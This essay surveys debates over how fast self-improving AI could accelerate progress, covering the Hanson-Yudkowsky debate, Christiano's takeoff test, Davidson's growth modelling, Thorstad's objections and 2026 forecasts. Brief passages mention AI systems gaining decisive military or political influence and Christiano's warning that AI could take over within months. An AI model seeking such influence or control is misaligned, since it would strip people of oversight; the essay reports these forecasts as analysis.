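Estimates of the AI feedback loop's strength fall both above and below the level at which progress would accelerate by itself. Forecasters who can't settle the question from AI data look to history for a starting guess, and they have argued for almost twenty years about how to use it.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

An outside view is a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. It works well for deadlines. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler and colleagues, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average but took 56. A supervisor who ignored their plans and looked up how long earlier students had taken would probably have predicted the time more accurately.

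*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued, mostly in late 2008, about whether AI could improve itself very quickly. Much of the argument was about method. Hanson wanted to rely on general ideas that researchers had already tested on many past cases, such as how innovations spread between competitors, and he distrusted concepts devised for a single event nobody had seen.

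Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and continue in secret until it can take over most industries. Tools have always helped to improve other tools, but such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

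The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to make people better at improving computers. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought that even a visit to the future would not have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

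Yudkowsky answered that an outside view works when the new case has the same causes as the old ones. Student theses are much alike, but a mind that redesigns itself changes what produces the growth. For decades, engineers made chips faster while their own brains stayed the same. If the engineers had been programs running on those chips, the past trend in chip speed would have been a poor guide to later progress. He thought the speed at which output became an input to further improvement partly explained why Engelbart had failed where human brains succeeded.

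The disagreement is hard to settle because AI belongs to more than one class of past cases. It can be grouped with other tools that improve tools, a very large class in which nearly every burst of growth faded, or treated as a possible successor to farming and industry, which puts it in a class of two or three cases, all of them enormous. An outside view doesn't determine which class to use. Yudkowsky's approach avoids that choice but relies on a causal model that nobody has tested.

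Experts were still divided along similar lines in July 2025, when CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automating AI research. Some saw AI's growing role as a sign that full automation was coming, and others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Developments since 2008 partly support each side. Progress has come from large companies employing thousands of researchers, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to a lone program improving itself. But AI now writes most of the code at those companies, a far larger contribution than Engelbart's tools made.

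### Christiano's four-year test

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano proposed a test for part of the dispute. As AI Impacts quotes it, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires 19% growth a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth on record for the world economy.

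He expected the slow version because slightly weaker AI that people already found worth using should come before AI that could double output in a year. Only an abrupt step would fail the test. Smooth acceleration on a hyperbola with Roodman's exponent of 0.55 would pass easily, since output would more than quadruple in the four years before the first one-year doubling began.

There may be a precedent for such a step. AI Impacts looked for a doubling of output that did not follow an earlier doubling over a period four times as long, and found that this most likely happened between 10,000 and 4000 BCE. In Roodman's series, output doubled about every 1,200 years between 5000 and 1000 BCE, after growing by less than a third in the previous 5,000 years. Those figures are largely guesswork, so this is weak evidence. Christiano himself once gave about a 30% chance that AI would fail his test.

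*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a forum post, objects that AI could improve gradually and still cause a sudden jump in world output, because it might be a negligible part of the economy until it was almost able to transform it. A reply to the post works out when this would happen. If AI is a perfect substitute for human work, total output is AI output plus human output. The table holds human output at 1.

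| Time | Total output if AI output triples yearly | Total output if AI output grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Four years before the first one-year doubling begins | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| One year before | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| When it begins | 2.00 | 1.13 |
| One year later | 4.00 | 2.25 |

If AI output triples each year, total output almost doubles in the four years beforehand, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. If AI output grows tenfold each year, total output rises by only an eighth in those four years. The dividing line is therefore a tripling each year, and the reply puts it in about the same place if AI and human work can't replace each other at all.

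According to Todd, the revenue of leading AI companies more than tripled in both 2024 and 2025. If AI's contribution to output kept growing that fast until it rivalled human work, the world would fail Christiano's test even without a sudden advance in AI. But an industry's growth normally slows long before it reaches that size, and revenue is an imperfect measure of AI's contribution.

World output is also a late indicator. AI systems could gain decisive military or political influence while they still accounted for little of it.

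### Whether crude versions come first

Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the question in a written exchange in 2021. Christiano mainly argued that a crude version of a capability normally arrives before a good one. People use the crude version, invest in improving it and adapt to it, which spreads the change over years. Yudkowsky agreed that crude versions usually exist but thought they might have little use. If so, they attract little investment and have little effect, and a further small improvement can still cause a sudden change.

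The history of technology supports parts of both views. The range and speed of aeroplanes improved gradually from crude early models, as Christiano would expect. But the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919, because planes that couldn't make the whole crossing didn't count towards it. The comparison with AI research therefore depends on whether partial automation is useful. It evidently is, since companies adopted AI for coding long before it could run a research project. That makes a sudden jump from no automation less likely, but it doesn't limit how fast the rest of the automation might follow.

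Christiano also gave an AI system an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky gave this outcome at least twice the probability, it is modest evidence for his approach. However, a Google DeepMind system had reached a silver-medal score the year before, so a weaker version did come first.

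### Davidson on growth of 30% a year

In a 2021 report, Davidson asked whether economics rules out growth in world output of more than 30% a year by 2100. He started with two trends that suggest different answers. Income per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. But growth in total world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise in growth took over six thousand years and the second about five hundred, so a simple extrapolation puts 30% only decades away.

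Without any theory, Davidson would give some weight to both the steady trend and the accelerating one. He would rely more on the steady trend for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and more on the accelerating trend over longer periods. He calls this the "ignorance story". Growth has risen greatly before, and people don't understand the reasons well enough to rule out another rise.

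Davidson then asked whether growth theory could improve on ignorance. Economists have found it surprisingly difficult to explain steady growth. Most of their models produce it only if some number has exactly the right value, and a slight change makes growth accelerate without limit or fade away. A 2020 model by Pietro Peretto avoids this by letting new firms spread research ever more thinly, but it implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population. Davidson puts about a 75% probability on the view that population growth has sustained modern growth, as in Charles Jones's theory. On that view, economic growth should slow as population growth does, and the recent steady period may be only a transition.

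AI could change this by restoring a feedback loop. Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable, but people stopped being accumulable when richer families began to have fewer children. Suppose machines have a 40% share in production and workers the rest. Doubling the machines alone raises output by only 32%, so investment has diminishing returns. If AI can do the workers' jobs, doubling both the machines and the AI systems doubles output. Better technology then makes each round of investment yield more, and growth accelerates.

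Davidson lists several objections to this argument. Growth of 30% is far outside the observed range, no part of the economy shows signs of an explosion, and models that predict an explosion also predict infinite output. Research has diminishing returns, and some tasks may resist automation. He also found a survey in which every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. But the experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, saw growth data only from 1900 onwards, and answered no questions about AI.

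The objection about the observed range is weaker than it looks, because growth of 3% would have been equally unprecedented in 1400. A model that predicts infinite output must fail eventually, but it may not fail before growth reaches 30%. Limits to automation are a more serious objection. If people still had to do a tenth of all work, and every worker moved to those tasks, output could rise tenfold before growth slowed again. That rise would average 26% a year if it took ten years.

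Davidson concludes that 30% annual growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is also plausible. The argument about AI depends much less on ancient population figures than Roodman's curve does, because models that economists built to describe modern growth produce the same result.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that this claim needs unusually strong evidence, because it requires growth to keep accelerating through many rounds of improvement.

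He doubts that it would, for several reasons. Good ideas become harder to find, as they did in the chip industry. A process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest essential part allows. Physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the supply of energy, eventually constrain hardware. Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear improvements in performance, for instance in chess and weather forecasting.

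Thorstad also finds the positive arguments weak. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that small differences in ability can produce large differences in what people design, comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replies that a comparison between humans doesn't show that differences in ability would keep having such large effects far beyond the human range.

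Those who expect rapid acceleration have answers to some of these points. Diminishing returns need not slow progress if automated research effort grows fast enough to offset them. Improvement in chess is linear in Elo points but, as Ord showed, exponential in the odds of winning. Physical limits exist, but nobody has shown that they are close to current AI. The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer because it depends on facts about AI research that companies mostly keep private.

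Much of the disagreement also disappears once forecasters specify what they are claiming. A loop that accelerated for five or six doublings and then levelled off would not make AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, so Thorstad could be right to doubt the singularity. But that loop could still compress several years of progress into one.

### What a handful of transitions can show

Forecasts from past transitions are fragile partly because there have been so few. Suppose farming and industry are the only two since 10,000 BCE, and new ones arrive at random at a constant average rate. That rate could be constant per year or, as Hanson assumes when dating the next growth mode, per doubling of output. The table compares these two possibilities, using Roodman's fifteen and a half doublings and assuming that output keeps growing by 3% a year until the next transition.

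| Rate is constant per | Average gap | Chance of a transition within a century | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 6,000 years | 2% | 0.2–6% |
| Doubling of output | 7.75 doublings | 42% | 6–86% |

The same two events support estimates that differ by a factor of about 25. The ranges are wide even if the chosen rule is correct, and the record is too short to show which rule is better. Forecasters who already expect an explosion, or doubt one, can find a reasonable-looking measure that supports either view. Christiano's test is useful partly because he fixed the measure before the outcome was known.

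Past transitions are also weaker evidence of how likely such events are than they seem, because the people who study them may exist only where they happened. Imagine a thousand isolated human populations, each with a 10% chance of developing farming and, if it does, a 10% chance of industrialising. About ten would do both. If economists who study growth appear only in industrial societies, all of them will see two successes out of two in their own history, although the chance of each was one in ten.

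Independent cases can show how much this matters. People began farming separately in several parts of the world, including the Middle East, China and Mexico, so farming was probably not a fluke. Industrialisation began once, in Britain, and spread before any other region could start independently, so nobody knows how long another region would have taken. This problem affects the steady growth that followed less, because economists could exist whether or not growth kept accelerating.

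The causes also differ between cases. Evolution produced better brains through natural selection, while the world economy grew through people, land and inventions. Roodman's exponent describes that economy and can't be transferred to AI software, where researchers can be copied instead of raised, but testing their ideas requires chips. A similar curve in two records is not evidence that similar feedback produced both. Knowledge of how feedback loops weaken carries over better, because any of them can slow when easy ideas or an essential input run out.

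### What forecasters use in 2026

Recent forecasts of self-improving AI draw more on AI data than on records of long-run growth. One example is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The paper uses history mainly for comparison. Chips helped to design better chips, but Chan and colleagues expect AI to do a much larger share of the work of improving AI. At the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated research workforce could grow 100-fold in months or years, while the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

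They also take diminishing returns from the historical record, but they use data on AI to judge whether AI could overcome them. They cite estimates that the returns to research effort are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Returns above 1 mean that progress accelerates. If returns stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

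That condition is hard to meet. Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stop the acceleration, and no direct evidence on how much long training runs, which can take three months or more, would limit it. On current trends, there would also be too little internet text after 2028 to sustain even today's pace. They conclude that an intelligence explosion is consistent with the evidence, but that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to start one.

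Forecasters working from similar data reach very different conclusions. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculated in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic two months later, several forecasters sharply shortened their timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median date for AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. The group's members gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

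METR's assessment was the largest single reason for the change, moving Lifland's forecast by about three years, although the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up depends heavily on three unreleased models. Forecasts from AI data can therefore be as sensitive to a few data points as forecasts from ancient history. Forecasters have also predicted too little acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had put the chance of acceleration as fast as METR found at about 4%.

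Christiano also now expects very rapid progress soon and has called for a pause, warning that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. This is compatible with his argument for smooth progress, since a smooth curve can be very steep. thezvi puts the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns that small errors in the estimated acceleration can change the predicted date substantially.

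All these dates depend on whether the feedback loop meets a bottleneck first. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck serious enough to stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But METR has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.
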